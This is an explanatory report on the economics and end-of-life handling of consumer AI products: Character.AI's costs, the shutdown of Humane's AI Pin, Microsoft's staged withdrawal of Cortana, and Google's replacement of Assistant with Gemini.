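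Character.AI failed even though it had millions of devoted users, had halved its computing bill and had roughly doubled its revenue. Other companies have also sold AI below cost. The critical newsletter post *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* quotes GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells a coding assistant, admitting that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount. GitHub said its pricing was no longer sustainable and moved to charging by use.

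But Koebler's headline is about AI in general, and the comparison with OpenAI doesn't support it. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which covers the direct cost of serving customers, was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Character.AI spent at least $1.89 per dollar of revenue on computing alone. If OpenAI counts some of the cost of serving users as marketing, as Cursor did, the 58 cents is too low. But even if its entire sales and marketing budget had gone to answering free users' questions, the total would be about $1.04 per dollar of revenue.

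OpenAI's loss that year came mainly from research and development spending, which may turn out to be a terrible investment. But OpenAI could stop developing new models and, for a while, make money on the ones it has. Character.AI had already stopped developing its own models and was still losing money.

The case is better evidence about cheap entertainment that people use for hours. Companies will pay Anthropic by the token because the work is worth more to them than the tokens cost. Very few people will pay by the minute to chat with an anime character, so Character.AI charges a low flat price or nothing and loses the most money on its heaviest users.

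Even that may not hold for every companion app. Sacra reports that Chai, a competitor, reached about $40 million in annualized revenue with more than 10 million users. That is at most 33 cents per user a month, barely more than Character.AI earned per user in its best month. But Chai cut its computing costs by using its own smaller models. Sacra doesn't show that Chai is profitable, so the example proves only that such a service could be run more cheaply. Character.AI had a team that might have built models like Chai's until Google hired its leaders.

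Falling prices for AI should also help a companion app more than a coding tool, because programmers want the newest model and pay for it, while many of Character.AI's users begged for the old ones back. If the computing bill falls another 30 percent next year, it will be $4.9 million a month, below the company's best month of revenue for the first time. An investor would have had to put in about $100 million to cover the year of losses until then, and the company still would not have earned enough to pay its staff.

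Smirks and Pangs has yet to show that the business can work. It leaves the old debts and lawsuits behind, but each conversation will still cost as much as before. To break even at Character.AI's peak revenue, it would have to cut computing and salary costs to 44 percent below their 2026 average, even if it had no other expenses. The quickest ways to do that are tighter limits on free use and cheaper models, and Character.AI's users have already objected to both.

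## Humane's AI Pin: a device that stopped when its servers did

In February 2025, the San Francisco startup Humane gave owners of its AI Pin, a small wearable computer, ten days' notice before the device stopped working. Character.AI, by contrast, kept its app running through its bankruptcy. Pin owners had also paid at least several hundred dollars for the device, so they lost a product they had bought as well as a service.

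### A phone without a screen

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, a married couple who had helped design the iPhone at Apple, founded Humane in 2018. Their pin attached to the wearer's clothes. It had a microphone, a camera and a laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm, but no screen or apps. Wearers spoke to it to ask questions, make calls, take notes or translate conversations.

Like Inflection, Humane raised most of its money before it had any sales. Humane (2023) announced a $100 million round from investors including Microsoft, Volvo's technology fund and OpenAI's Sam Altman, 13 months before the pin went on general sale. Press accounts put the total it raised at $230 million (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*) or more than $240 million (Lazzaro, 2025, *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils of the AI race*).

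The pin went on general sale in the US on April 11, 2024. Humane charged $699 for the basic version, including spare batteries and a charging case, and $799 for the other two finishes (Humane, 2024). Buyers also had to buy a $24 monthly plan, which covered a phone line on T-Mobile's network, online storage and unlimited questions to the AI.

That was a more promising revenue model than Inflection's, since every customer paid at the start and every month afterward. But it needed many customers. Humane hoped to ship 100,000 pins in 2024. By early April it had about 10,000 orders, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in Engadget's *Humane is said to be seeking a $1 billion buyout*.

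### Returns and a recall

Reviewers found the pin slow and unreliable. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". Lazzaro quotes David Pierce of The Verge, who tested it for two weeks and judged it "so thoroughly unfinished and so totally broken" that he couldn't think of anyone to recommend it to.

Customers returned more AI Pins than they bought between May and August 2024, according to internal sales data obtained by The Verge. The technology blogger Gruber (2024) quotes The Verge's report that customers still had about 8,000 pins in June and closer to 7,000 in August. Humane couldn't resell the returned pins because a restriction involving T-Mobile prevented it from assigning them to new owners.

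MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) gives total sales of about $9 million and returns of $1 million. The figures aren't quite consistent, because 3,000 returned pins at $699 each would come to about $2.1 million. A Humane spokesperson complained of "inaccuracies" in The Verge's report but didn't identify any, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell them*.

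The recall of the pin's charging case provides a separate check on the sales figure. In June 2024 Humane told owners to stop using the case because its battery might catch fire, and gave them two free months of service. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published a formal recall that October, *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), covering about 10,500 cases. One case had overheated and melted, but no one was injured. Since the case came with the pin, Humane is very unlikely to have sold many more than 10,000 pins by then.

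With 7,000 subscribers, the plan would have brought in $168,000 a month, or about $2 million a year. Humane had to pay T-Mobile, its cloud suppliers and the companies whose AI models it used out of that money, before paying its own staff. Even 100,000 subscribers would have paid only about $29 million a year. In October 2024 Humane cut the pin's price to $499, without the original accessories.

### What HP bought

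Humane had been trying to sell itself for more than $1 billion since the spring. According to the *New York Times*, it began talking to the computer maker HP about a week after the reviews came out. On February 18, 2025, HP (2025) announced that it would pay $116 million, about half of what investors had put into Humane.

For that price HP got Cosmos, the pin's operating system, as well as more than 300 patents and patent applications and a group of engineers. HP planned to use them to add AI to its laptops, printers and conference-room equipment. Most of Humane's employees moved to HP, including both founders. As in Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the buyer took the staff but not the product. Unlike Inflection, Humane didn't keep its product running, and it stopped selling the pin the same day.

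HP didn't want the pin business, probably because few people used the pin and whoever ran it would have had to keep paying for servers, security updates and the recall.

### Ten days

Existing pins would work until noon Pacific time on February 28. After that, they would no longer make calls, send messages, answer questions or connect to .Center, the website where owners managed their accounts. Humane told customers that "offline features like battery level" would still work (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

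Humane refunded only pins shipped on or after November 15, 2024, and only if the owner applied by February 27. None of the roughly 7,000 pins that customers had in August 2024 qualified. Someone who bought the cheapest version in April 2024 and kept the plan had paid more than $900 by the shutdown, even with the two free months. According to PetaPixel's *Humane’s AI Pin is Dead and All Devices Will Stop Working* (2025), Humane did refund subscription fees that customers had paid for the period after February 28.

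Humane also deleted all customer data from its servers when it shut them down, so owners had ten days to download their photos, videos and notes. That was little time for anyone who was traveling or didn't read the email. But the deletion at least kept the data from being sold, a protection Character.AI's users couldn't count on.

Some owners were still waiting for a replacement charging case. Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days* reports that Humane would instead refund the part of the price it had allocated to the case, which was $129 for those who had bought it in the bundle. By June 2025 no one was left to pay those refunds, and a few thousand people might still have had the case, which was a fire hazard. The CPSC changed its recall notice to tell owners that Humane was no longer in business and that they should destroy the case and discard it.

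### Why a working pin stopped

The shutdown on February 28 didn't damage the pin itself. Before then, the pin sent a wearer's questions over T-Mobile's network to Humane's servers, which passed them to an AI model, such as one from OpenAI or Google, and returned the answers. T-Mobile, OpenAI and Google stayed in business, but owners had a contract only with Humane, which paid the other companies, and they had no way to replace Humane. Humane said in its notice that the pin wouldn't work with another phone company.

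A smartphone owner in the same position could change carriers or install a different assistant. Most of the pin's functions depended on outside services, to varying degrees.

| Function | What it needed besides the pin | What would have kept it working |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and translation | Humane's servers and an AI model | Another server and model, or a small model on the pin |
| Calls and texts | A Humane plan on T-Mobile's network | Permission to use another carrier |
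| Photos and notes | Humane's storage and website | A direct connection to the owner's computer |
| Battery level | Nothing | It kept working |

Functions that a device can carry out by itself are the simplest protection, because nobody has to do anything when the company closes. A pin that could still take photos and copy them to a laptop would not have been worth $699, but owners could have used it as a camera. Answering questions locally is harder. The pin's answers were already poor when it used large models, and a model small enough to run on a battery-powered pin would have given worse ones.

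Humane could also have published its server code so that owners or volunteers could run their own servers. Techdirt's *Another Startup Implosion Set To Brick $700 ‘AI Pins’* criticizes it for not doing so. But Cosmos was a large part of what HP was paying for, and HP would have paid less for software that anyone could download. As a compromise, Humane might have released a final update that let each pin connect to a server of its owner's choice, and left outsiders to write the server program. That would have been risky, since the pin had a camera and a microphone and would have received no more security updates.

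The third possibility is a maintenance fund, money set aside to keep a service running after its maker stops supporting it. At the price of the monthly plan, two years of service for 7,000 pins would have cost about $4 million, or 3.5 percent of what HP paid. The real cost might have been higher, because the servers need a few engineers however few people use them. The fund also has to be set up before the company gets into trouble and held by someone else, or creditors can claim it. Collecting two years of fees in advance would have added $576 to the price of a $699 device that was already hard to sell.

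### How Moxie's owners kept their robots

In December 2024, two months before Humane's announcement, Embodied announced that it was closing and expected its Moxie robots to stop working within days, as Axios reported in *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie, which cost $799, talked with children and helped them practice social skills. Embodied offered no refunds, and parents had to explain the shutdown to their children.

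Embodied had run out of money. According to its *Closing FAQs*, an investor who had agreed to lead a new funding round withdrew at the last minute, and the company couldn't find a replacement in time.

But after customers protested and offered suggestions, a group of Embodied's former engineers began writing OpenMoxie, a program that does the job of Embodied's servers on a computer in the owner's home. OSnews reported that the plan was also to publish all the source code so that other people could maintain it. Embodied kept its servers running long enough to release the program, and said in its letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, that it would switch them off by January 30, 2025.

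The rescue depended on those extra weeks because each robot needed a final update, which owners had to install while Embodied's servers were still running. A family that had put Moxie away after the first announcement could easily have missed it. OpenMoxie also requires parents to do work that a company used to do, and no company is responsible if it stops working.

Still, Moxie's owners did better than the pin's, although Embodied was in deeper financial trouble than Humane. One likely reason is that Embodied had found nobody to pay for its software, so it gave up little by releasing it. When a company does find a buyer for its technology, the people who already own the device can end up worse off.

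### What the law required

US law did not specify how long a company must support a connected device. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a November 2024 report, the FTC warned that advertising a feature and then failing to provide the software updates it needs could be deceptive.

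The nearest precedent is from 2016, when Nest Labs shut down a $300 home hub it had still been selling 18 months earlier. The FTC investigated and took no action, partly because Nest refunded its customers in full. Humane's customers had owned their pins for less time, and most got no refund.

The sale to HP made it harder to hold anyone responsible. A company that merges with another generally takes on its obligations, but a company that buys only assets, such as software and patents, usually doesn't. Courts make exceptions, including for a sale that is effectively a merger. Consumer Reports argues that the HP sale might fit that exception, because HP took the operating system and the leadership, and almost nothing remained of Humane afterward. HP's best answer is that it never sold a pin and didn't intend to continue the product.

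Consumer Reports calculates that buying back 8,000 pins at full price would have cost $5.6 million, less than 5 percent of the $116 million HP paid Humane. Humane could also have paid for the refunds, since the money went to the company before any of it reached investors, but few people will sue to recover $700.

Humane's one-year warranty probably did not cover the shutdown, even though pins first reached customers in April 2024 and so were all less than a year old. It would have covered a faulty speaker, but it excluded software and any loss of access caused by the company ending a customer's account. Consumer Reports thinks buyers would have expected it to cover the features they lost. Buyers have a stronger argument that it was deceptive to sell a $699 assistant without mentioning that it might last ten months.

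Humane sold the pin only in the US, but European buyers would have had a clearer claim. Under the EU's Sale of Goods Directive, which member states have applied since 2022, a cloud service counts as part of the product if it comes with the device and the device needs it to work. The seller is liable for at least two years if that service fails. If the seller can't restore it, the buyer can return the device for a refund.

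The buyer's claim is against the seller, so it is most useful when the device came from an ordinary shop that is still in business. Humane sold the pin mainly through its own website. A European who bought one there would have had a good legal claim, but it might have been worth little because the company was closing.

The EU has since added to these rules. From September 27, 2026, sellers must tell customers before they buy how long a device will receive software updates, if the manufacturer has provided that information. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws for at least five years in most cases. A manufacturer that is about to close will also have to warn its users and the authorities. Neither law would have required Humane, which did warn its users, to keep its servers running.

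## Cortana: withdrawn by Microsoft in stages

Microsoft withdrew its voice assistant, Cortana, one part at a time over more than four years. It could have paid for Cortana indefinitely, having taken in $22.6 billion in the spring quarter of 2016 alone, and it had put the assistant in front of hundreds of millions of people by building it into Windows 10. Humane, by contrast, closed the AI Pin on ten days' notice because nobody wanted to keep paying for its servers.

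### From the phone to the taskbar

Microsoft released Cortana in April 2014 for its Windows phones and named it after an AI character in its *Halo* video games. Users could speak or type to set reminders, check their calendars or ask questions, which Cortana answered using Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It could also give a reminder when the user reached a certain place or next contacted a certain person.

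Few people had the phones, though. Microsoft sold 13.8 million Lumia smartphones in the year to June 2016, and its phone revenue fell 56 percent, according to its *FY16 Q4* results. So Cortana came to depend on PCs. When Microsoft launched Windows 10 in 2015, it put Cortana in the taskbar's search box. It also released apps for Android phones and iPhones that December, but people had to find and install them, and iPhones already came with Siri.

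With Cortana on the taskbar, Microsoft was soon reporting large user numbers. In July 2016 it told investors that the Cortana search box had more than 100 million monthly users (Microsoft, 2016). At its developer conference in May 2017, it announced that 500 million devices were running Windows 10 (Microsoft, 2017). It also put Cortana's monthly users at 141 million, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft says Cortana now has more than 141 million monthly users* (2017). That October, Microsoft's *Hey Cortana, set a reminder* put the figure at 148 million.

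| Date | Monthly Cortana users | Windows 10 devices | Users per 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Over 100 million | Over 350 million | About 29 |
| May 2017 | 141 million | 500 million | 28 |
| October 2017 | 148 million | Over 500 million | Under 30 |

The counts are approximate. Two days before the conference, Microsoft (2017) reported more than 145 million users when it announced a Cortana speaker. The 2017 figures also include people on iPhones, Android phones and the Xbox, so a smaller share of PC owners used Cortana than the table suggests.

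A bigger problem is that Microsoft's usage figure covered typing, speaking and even notifications based on something the user had entered earlier. Windows Central reported that the company could not say how many people spoke to Cortana. Someone who pressed the Windows key and typed "Outlook" to open their email was using the Cortana search box, but Thurrott's *Dissection* argued that this was a basic search and shouldn't count.

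People used Cortana much less than Siri. Digital Trends' *Cortana has answered 6 billion voice queries since Windows 10 launch* took that number as a sign that people found the assistant useful. By July 2016 Cortana had answered 8 billion questions in total, or about 80 for each of its 100 million users. Thurrott noted that Apple was reporting 2 billion Siri requests a week by that autumn, so Siri handled about as many in a month as Cortana had in total by July.

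### The removals

In January 2019, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he no longer saw Cortana as a direct competitor to Amazon's Alexa. That spring, Microsoft separated Cortana from the Windows search box. By September, it was letting Windows 10 users call up Alexa by voice on their laptops, where Cortana had its best position, and it then began to close Cortana down.

| Date | What Microsoft removed | What was left |
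|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | The phone app in the UK and other markets outside the US | The US phone app, Windows and the speaker |
| Spring 2020 | Music, smart-home control and outside companies' functions in Windows 10 | Calendar, email and reminders in US English, and Bing answers elsewhere |
| September 2020 | Outside companies' functions everywhere | Microsoft's own functions |
| Early 2021 | The phone app in the US, and Cortana on the speaker | Windows, Outlook and Teams |
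| Late 2021 | Cortana's place on the taskbar and in the setup of Windows 11 | An app that users had to look for |
| 2023 | The Windows app | Teams and Outlook |
| Fall 2023 | Cortana in Teams and most of its functions in Outlook | Two voice features in Outlook |
| June 2024 | Those two features, voice search and Play My Emails | Nothing |

When the US phone app closed on March 31, 2021, people could no longer use it to open the reminders and lists they had made there, ITPro's *Microsoft retires Cortana mobile app* (2021) reported. They could still open them through Cortana on a Windows 10 PC and some other Microsoft programs.

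Sources give different dates for the shutdown of Cortana on Windows. Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana* puts it in spring 2023, but Microsoft only announced the change on June 2 of that year, and said then that support would end late in the year. Gizmodo's *Sorry, Chief, Microsoft Cortana Is Finally Dead* (2023) reported in August that people who opened the app were getting a message that it was "deprecated", meaning no longer supported. August is probably the better guide to when people lost it. Microsoft's "spring" may refer to the announcement, since June 2 is technically still spring.

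### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft usually presented a removal as a change of focus. *Cortana in the upcoming Windows 10 release* (February 2020) promised an assistant "focused on your productivity" that would find files, manage email and keep track of meetings. It mentioned the loss of music, smart-home control and third-party functions only in a late paragraph about "Cortana's evolution". At first, users outside the US got only chat and Bing search, without the productivity functions.

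That July Microsoft explained more frankly that it was changing some "U.S. consumer-centric features and functionalities with lower usage". It published no usage figures, so outsiders couldn't check the claim, but it is easy to believe. Microsoft also told people losing the phone app that they could manage their calendars and email through Cortana in Windows 10, Outlook and Teams. By the end of 2023 it had closed Cortana in Windows and Teams and removed most of it from Outlook, so anyone who took this advice had to move again in less than three years.

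Microsoft cut Cortana's entertainment and household functions first because it wanted an assistant for office work, then cut the office functions too. Its focus on productivity therefore explains the order of the removals much better than it explains Cortana's eventual withdrawal.

Microsoft's reason for withdrawing Cortana was an especially poor fit for the Invoke, a $199.95 Cortana speaker that the audio company Harman Kardon had released in October 2017. Microsoft said it was removing Cortana because "few users engage in the productivity tasks" on the device, but acknowledged that most owners used it to play music.

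Still, the Invoke's owners did better than the AI Pin's. A software update turned the Invoke into an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, and Microsoft offered a gift card to US owners who had been using Cortana on it. Owners lost voice control, hands-free calls and the ability to control lights and thermostats through the speaker, and they couldn't replace Cortana with another assistant.

In 2023 Microsoft suggested that Windows users replace Cortana with Copilot, its new AI assistant, or Voice access, a Windows 11 feature for controlling a PC and dictating text by voice, even offline. Gizmodo pointed out that people who stayed on Windows 10 got neither and had only the AI chatbot in Bing.

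### Why Cortana failed

The lack of a successful phone is the best-supported explanation for Cortana's decline. People want reminders about places and errands on their phones, and MarTech's *Cortana’s got mad skills but faces big distribution challenges vs. rivals* identified the missing mobile platform as a major obstacle in 2017, before Microsoft began the removals. It can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon had no successful phone either. Amazon put Alexa in a speaker, the Echo, and had reportedly sold 3 million by the spring of 2017. Microsoft's answer, the Invoke, arrived about three years after the first Echo.

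Cortana also had few skills, the term Microsoft and Amazon used for functions built by outside companies. Alexa already had about 10,000 when Microsoft opened its tools to developers in May 2017, according to TechCentral.ie's *Windows 10’s 500m devices snub Cortana* (2017), and Microsoft's tools were a preview that worked only in the US. Developers could convert an Alexa skill for Cortana, so the work deterred them less than Microsoft's inability to tell them how many people would use it. The shortage of developers looks more like a result of Cortana's low use than a cause, though it can't have helped.

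Poor quality is a weaker explanation for Cortana's withdrawal. Cortana was limited, particularly outside the US, but so were its rivals, and they survived. In 2017, MarTech was impressed that Cortana could combine Gmail and Outlook messages into one spoken summary. A better assistant might have overcome the lack of a phone, but nothing suggests that Cortana was much worse than Siri.

Money is a more interesting explanation. Cortana's users paid nothing, but the search box earned advertising revenue through Bing, which made a profit for the full year to June 2016. Microsoft told investors that Windows 10 devices had brought in more than 40 percent of its search revenue that June. Some of that came from ordinary browser searches rather than Cortana. But Microsoft evidently valued the connection, because in April 2016 it stopped other search engines and browsers from handling searches made through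 Cortana.

In 2019, Microsoft separated Cortana from the search box and kept the search box. The part still called Cortana cost money to run and brought in no advertising. Microsoft didn't give this as a reason, and never had to, because it didn't publish Cortana's costs. But the sequence is consistent with Microsoft having worked out which half made money.

Copilot can explain only the last stage of Cortana's withdrawal. When Microsoft released the chatbot that became Copilot in February 2023, the company had already closed Cortana's phone apps, ended outside skills, turned the Invoke into a Bluetooth speaker and taken Cortana off the taskbar. Having a much more capable assistant gave Microsoft a good reason to complete the withdrawal in 2023, and something to offer the remaining users.

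### What the taskbar achieved

Cortana's default place on the taskbar brought it 100 million monthly users within a year, far more than Inflection's Pi ever had. It also sent searches to Bing.

Bundling Cortana with Windows 10 does not seem to have made people fond of it. Between July 2016 and May 2017, the number of Windows 10 devices rose by about 43 percent and the number of Cortana users by about 41 percent. If people had been finding Cortana useful and telling their friends, the number of users should have grown faster than the number of devices. Later buyers of Windows 10 may have been less interested in talking to a computer, which could hide growing enthusiasm among earlier ones. But enthusiasts would probably have installed the phone app as well, and Microsoft closed the app first.

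The taskbar also made Cortana easy to remove. Most people who had used its box to open programs such as Outlook lost nothing in 2019, because the box was still there and still opened them. Microsoft didn't have to win over its 141 million Cortana users to a replacement, and many of them may never have known they were using Cortana.

### Copilot on the same computers

In more than three years with Copilot, Microsoft has clearly done better on revenue than it did with Cortana. *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, had passed 30 million paid seats by July 2026. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) put the figure at 20 million a quarter earlier. At the launch price of $30 per seat a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year.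 The real sum is probably lower, since large customers negotiate discounts, but Cortana had no equivalent revenue.

A seat is a license that an employer buys, whether or not anyone uses it, so this number has a weakness similar to that of the old Cortana count. In October Microsoft gave growth rates instead of a new user total. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, daily users were up nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. This impressive growth suggests that people are opening what their employers bought, but without a starting figure we can't tell how many.

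Microsoft's decisions about where Copilot appears look much more familiar. In April 2026, under public pressure, Microsoft let people remove Copilot from Windows 11. Two months later it began installing Copilot with Office updates on business computers outside the European Union, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026). Home users were exempt, and company administrators could block the installation, though the settings were scattered.

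Microsoft had also been testing a box called Ask Copilot, which would replace the search box on the taskbar, where Cortana used to be. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reported that Microsoft withdrew the box from testing in August and described the withdrawal as temporary. This time the box was optional, and it was built by a different team from the one behind Windows Search. Anyone using it got the ordinary search box back.

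More removals followed in the autumn:

- In Teams, Microsoft planned to drop a Copilot shortcut from the chat list in October. People who used it had been getting a reduced version of the assistant, according to Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list*.
- In File Explorer, the Windows program for browsing files, eight AI commands were to go. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11 y retira 8 funciones*, connects this to Microsoft's promise to put AI in fewer places, while Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, notes that the functions themselves survive elsewhere.

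Microsoft is removing shortcuts to Copilot but adding functions to it, whereas in 2020 it removed functions from Cortana. At the IFA trade show in September, the company said it wanted fewer Copilot buttons and deeper AI in Windows, as Claessens (2026) reported in *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*. It is also merging its consumer and business assistants into one app for chat, coding and tasks that the AI carries out by itself, which *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) calls a strategic reset.

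Microsoft is also using defaults differently with Copilot. From December 1, 2026, small and midsize businesses with Copilot licenses get usage-based billing unless someone turns it off, so heavy use of eligible services adds to their bills. Cortana's default placement could only lead to more searches, while this default can bring in revenue directly. Customers who are charged extra will form a clear opinion about whether Copilot is worth it.

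Microsoft could most easily repeat the old pattern with the consumer version of Copilot, which Inflection's former staff joined the company to work on. Copilot's 30 million seats are business licenses, and the new combined app is aimed at work, as Cortana was from 2020. Microsoft can't casually drop an assistant that companies have bought for tens of thousands of employees at a time, but people who use Copilot at home for free have no more leverage over Microsoft than Cortana's users had.

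## Google Assistant: replaced by Gemini

Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, even though Assistant had more than three times as many users as Cortana ever did. Google began removing Assistant from Android phones in September 2026 and will switch it off on smart speakers in August 2027. Gemini runs on the large AI models Google developed to compete with ChatGPT.

People who talk to their phones and speakers will therefore still get an answer, unlike owners of Humane's AI Pin. Users disagree about whether Gemini handles small tasks as well as Assistant did.

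### An assistant on a billion devices

Google launched Assistant in 2016 in a messaging app called Allo and on its first smart speaker, Google Home. Assistant soon spread to most Android phones, and to iPhones, televisions, watches, headphones and cars. By 2020 it was on more than a billion devices, and more than 500 million people used it each month to set timers, turn on lights, play music or look things up.

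Users paid nothing for Assistant, though Google had several ways to earn money from it indirectly. It sold speakers, and in 2017 it let people order goods by voice through Google Express, its shopping service. In 2019 it reportedly began testing advertisements in Assistant's answers. It probably also hoped to keep people asking Google their questions as they moved from typing to talking. But a speaker can read out only one advertisement at a time, whereas a page of search results can show several, and few people would tolerate an advertisement after asking Assistant to turn on a light. Google doesn't report what Assistant costs or earns, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever covered its costs.

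One change suggests that Google valued the search function most. Dukellis (2024), the vice president in charge of Assistant, announced in *Changes we’re making to Google Assistant* that the microphone icon in Google's search bar would bring up search results and no longer carry out commands such as turning on the lights. Dukellis explained that people mostly used the icon for searching. That may well be true, but search results are also where Google sells advertising. Microsoft had similarly separated search from Cortana in 2019.

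### What Google removed first

From December 2016, outside companies could build voice apps for Assistant, similar to Alexa's skills. Uber, Domino's and NBC News were among the first to do so. Google shut down these conversational apps on June 12, 2023.

The next January, Google announced that it would remove 17 Assistant features. People would no longer be able to use their voices to send an email, reschedule a calendar event, make a payment or run a stopwatch on a speaker. Google began warning users on January 26 and planned to drop most of the features a month later, according to HotHardware's *Google Assistant Is Losing A Slew Of Features And Users Are Unhappy* (2024), which considered many of them minor. Dukellis called them "underutilized" but, like Microsoft with Cortana, gave no usage figures. The Independent noted that the announcement came soon after Google said it would lay off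 about 1,000 employees. *Google Assistant Snips 17 Features* (2024) reported that hundreds of the lost jobs were in the Assistant team, and that Google was shifting its strategy to generative AI.

Google removed more features in 2025, including interpreter mode, which translated a live conversation between two people. Google suggests a substitute for most of what it removed, but some substitutes are weak. For example, former users of interpreter mode can still ask Assistant to translate a single word or phrase.

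Some users believe that Google made Assistant worse on purpose so that Gemini would look better. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, quotes several of them and partly supports their claim. She writes that Google presented the 2024 cuts as a way to improve quality, but made the 2025 cuts specifically to move devices to Gemini. That doesn't prove that Google sabotaged the commands it kept. An assistant whose developers have lost their jobs or moved to another project will probably get worse without anyone planning it, and users would notice the same decline either way.

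### A deadline that moved

Gemini became an optional replacement for Assistant on Android phones in February 2024, and later that year Google made it the default on its new Pixel 9. On March 14, 2025, Google product director Marquardt (2025) announced in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* that Assistant would disappear from most phones "later this year". Marquardt added that Gemini could now play music, set timers and work from a locked screen, which were among the features users had requested most.

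Google missed the deadline. Late in 2025 it said it would continue moving people to Gemini "into 2026" to ensure "a seamless transition", as quoted in BGR's *Google Mysteriously Delays Gemini Replacing Google Assistant On Its Devices* (2025). Engadget's *Google Assistant will stick around a bit longer than expected* (2025) noted that Google had promised more details in the coming months, so the delay could last beyond early 2026, and it did.

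In early August 2026, Google emailed users that it would begin removing Google Assistant from Android phones on September 4. The removal would take several weeks, and users could not switch back once it reached their phone (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*). By September 28, the change seemed to be widespread (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). The next day, Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that the menu option to return to Assistant was missing from three of his phones, all running a test version of the Google app.

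Other devices are on different schedules. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) gives the date for speakers, which Google announced in November. According to TechRadar's *Google Assistant will shut down for good on Android and Wear OS*, Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on the dashboard, loses Assistant when the phone does, while cars with Google's software built in keep it.

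| Device | How long Assistant lasts |
|---|---|
| Most Android phones and tablets | Removed over several weeks from September 4, 2026 |
| Paired watches and headphones, and Android Auto | Removed along with the phone's |
| Phones too old or too limited for Gemini, or in countries without it | No date yet |
| Cars with Google built in | No date yet |
| Smart speakers and displays | Until August 2, 2027 |

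A phone needs at least 2 gigabytes of memory and a fairly recent version of Android to run Gemini. For now, only people whose phones can't run it, or who live in countries where it isn't available, can keep Assistant on their phones.

### Who answers to "Hey Google"

People open Assistant by saying "Hey Google" or, on many phones, by holding down the power button. Neither action names a product, and Google's software decides which assistant opens. Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* explains that the phrase opens Gemini on any device that has it and Assistant on the rest.

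Google could therefore move people to Gemini without persuading them to download it or learn its name. Gemini also takes over some of their preferences and history from Assistant. In most countries, for example, it checks a person's recent Assistant calls and messages to work out whom they want to call.

Before September 2026, people who disliked Gemini could go back to Assistant through a menu. Many people probably preferred not to switch at all. In March 2025, a year after Gemini became available, Marquardt wrote that "millions" had moved to it, while Dukellis had put Assistant's users in the hundreds of millions. If a hundred million people had switched, Google would probably have said so. On speakers, Google kept sending notifications about the upgrade. Steele describes the owner of a small Google speaker who resisted for some time, then upgraded to stop them.

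Keeping the phrase "Hey Google" was also considerate, because households that have said it for ten years don't have to learn anything new. Google could hardly have been expected to run two assistants forever. In September, users lost the option to switch back from Gemini, which until then had only been the default. Anyone who didn't want Gemini had to do without a Google assistant.

### Timers and light switches

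The most common complaint is that Gemini is unreliable. TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'* collected five objections from Reddit in August 2026, and the main one was that Gemini is bad at simple tasks. Some people threatened to stop buying Pixel or Android phones. Simons found Reddit users who said Assistant had been more dependable for controlling smart-home devices and running routines, which perform a set of actions on a single command. Others object that Gemini gets simple facts wrong.

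Assistant could carry out certain commands without an internet connection, for example on the subway or in a basement. According to Simons, the Gemini app can't carry out any commands offline.

The third problem is speed, which Google has done the most to address. Google acknowledged on its comparison page that Gemini could take longer over simple requests because it relies on large AI models. Assistant was faster partly because it only had to recognize one of the commands it knew and carry it out. A large model can work out what an unusual request means, but it does far more computing than Assistant did for a simple command such as turning off a lamp.

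In November 2026 Google finished releasing an update that made Gemini quicker at common smart-home commands on its speakers and fixed bugs that affected follow-up commands and stopping music (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). The owner who had given in to the notifications was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. Another user told the same forum that the devices had gone "from unusable to usable". These comments are self-selected, like the complaints, so they can't show that most people are now happy. But they suggest that at least some of the anger was about a fault Google could fix, rather than about change itself.

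### Google's test, without the numbers

Google tells critics that people were "more successful" with Gemini than with Assistant in side-by-side testing because Gemini understands natural language better. It didn't publish the success rates, the tasks or the number of participants, and the critics have no measurements of their own.

Google and its critics could both be right. Suppose someone makes 18 simple requests a day, such as setting timers and turning on lights, and asks two harder questions. The success rates below are invented.

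| | Assistant | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on simple requests | 98 percent | 93 percent |
| Success rate on harder questions | 40 percent | 90 percent |
| Successful requests per day | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Failed simple requests per day | 0.4 | 1.3 |

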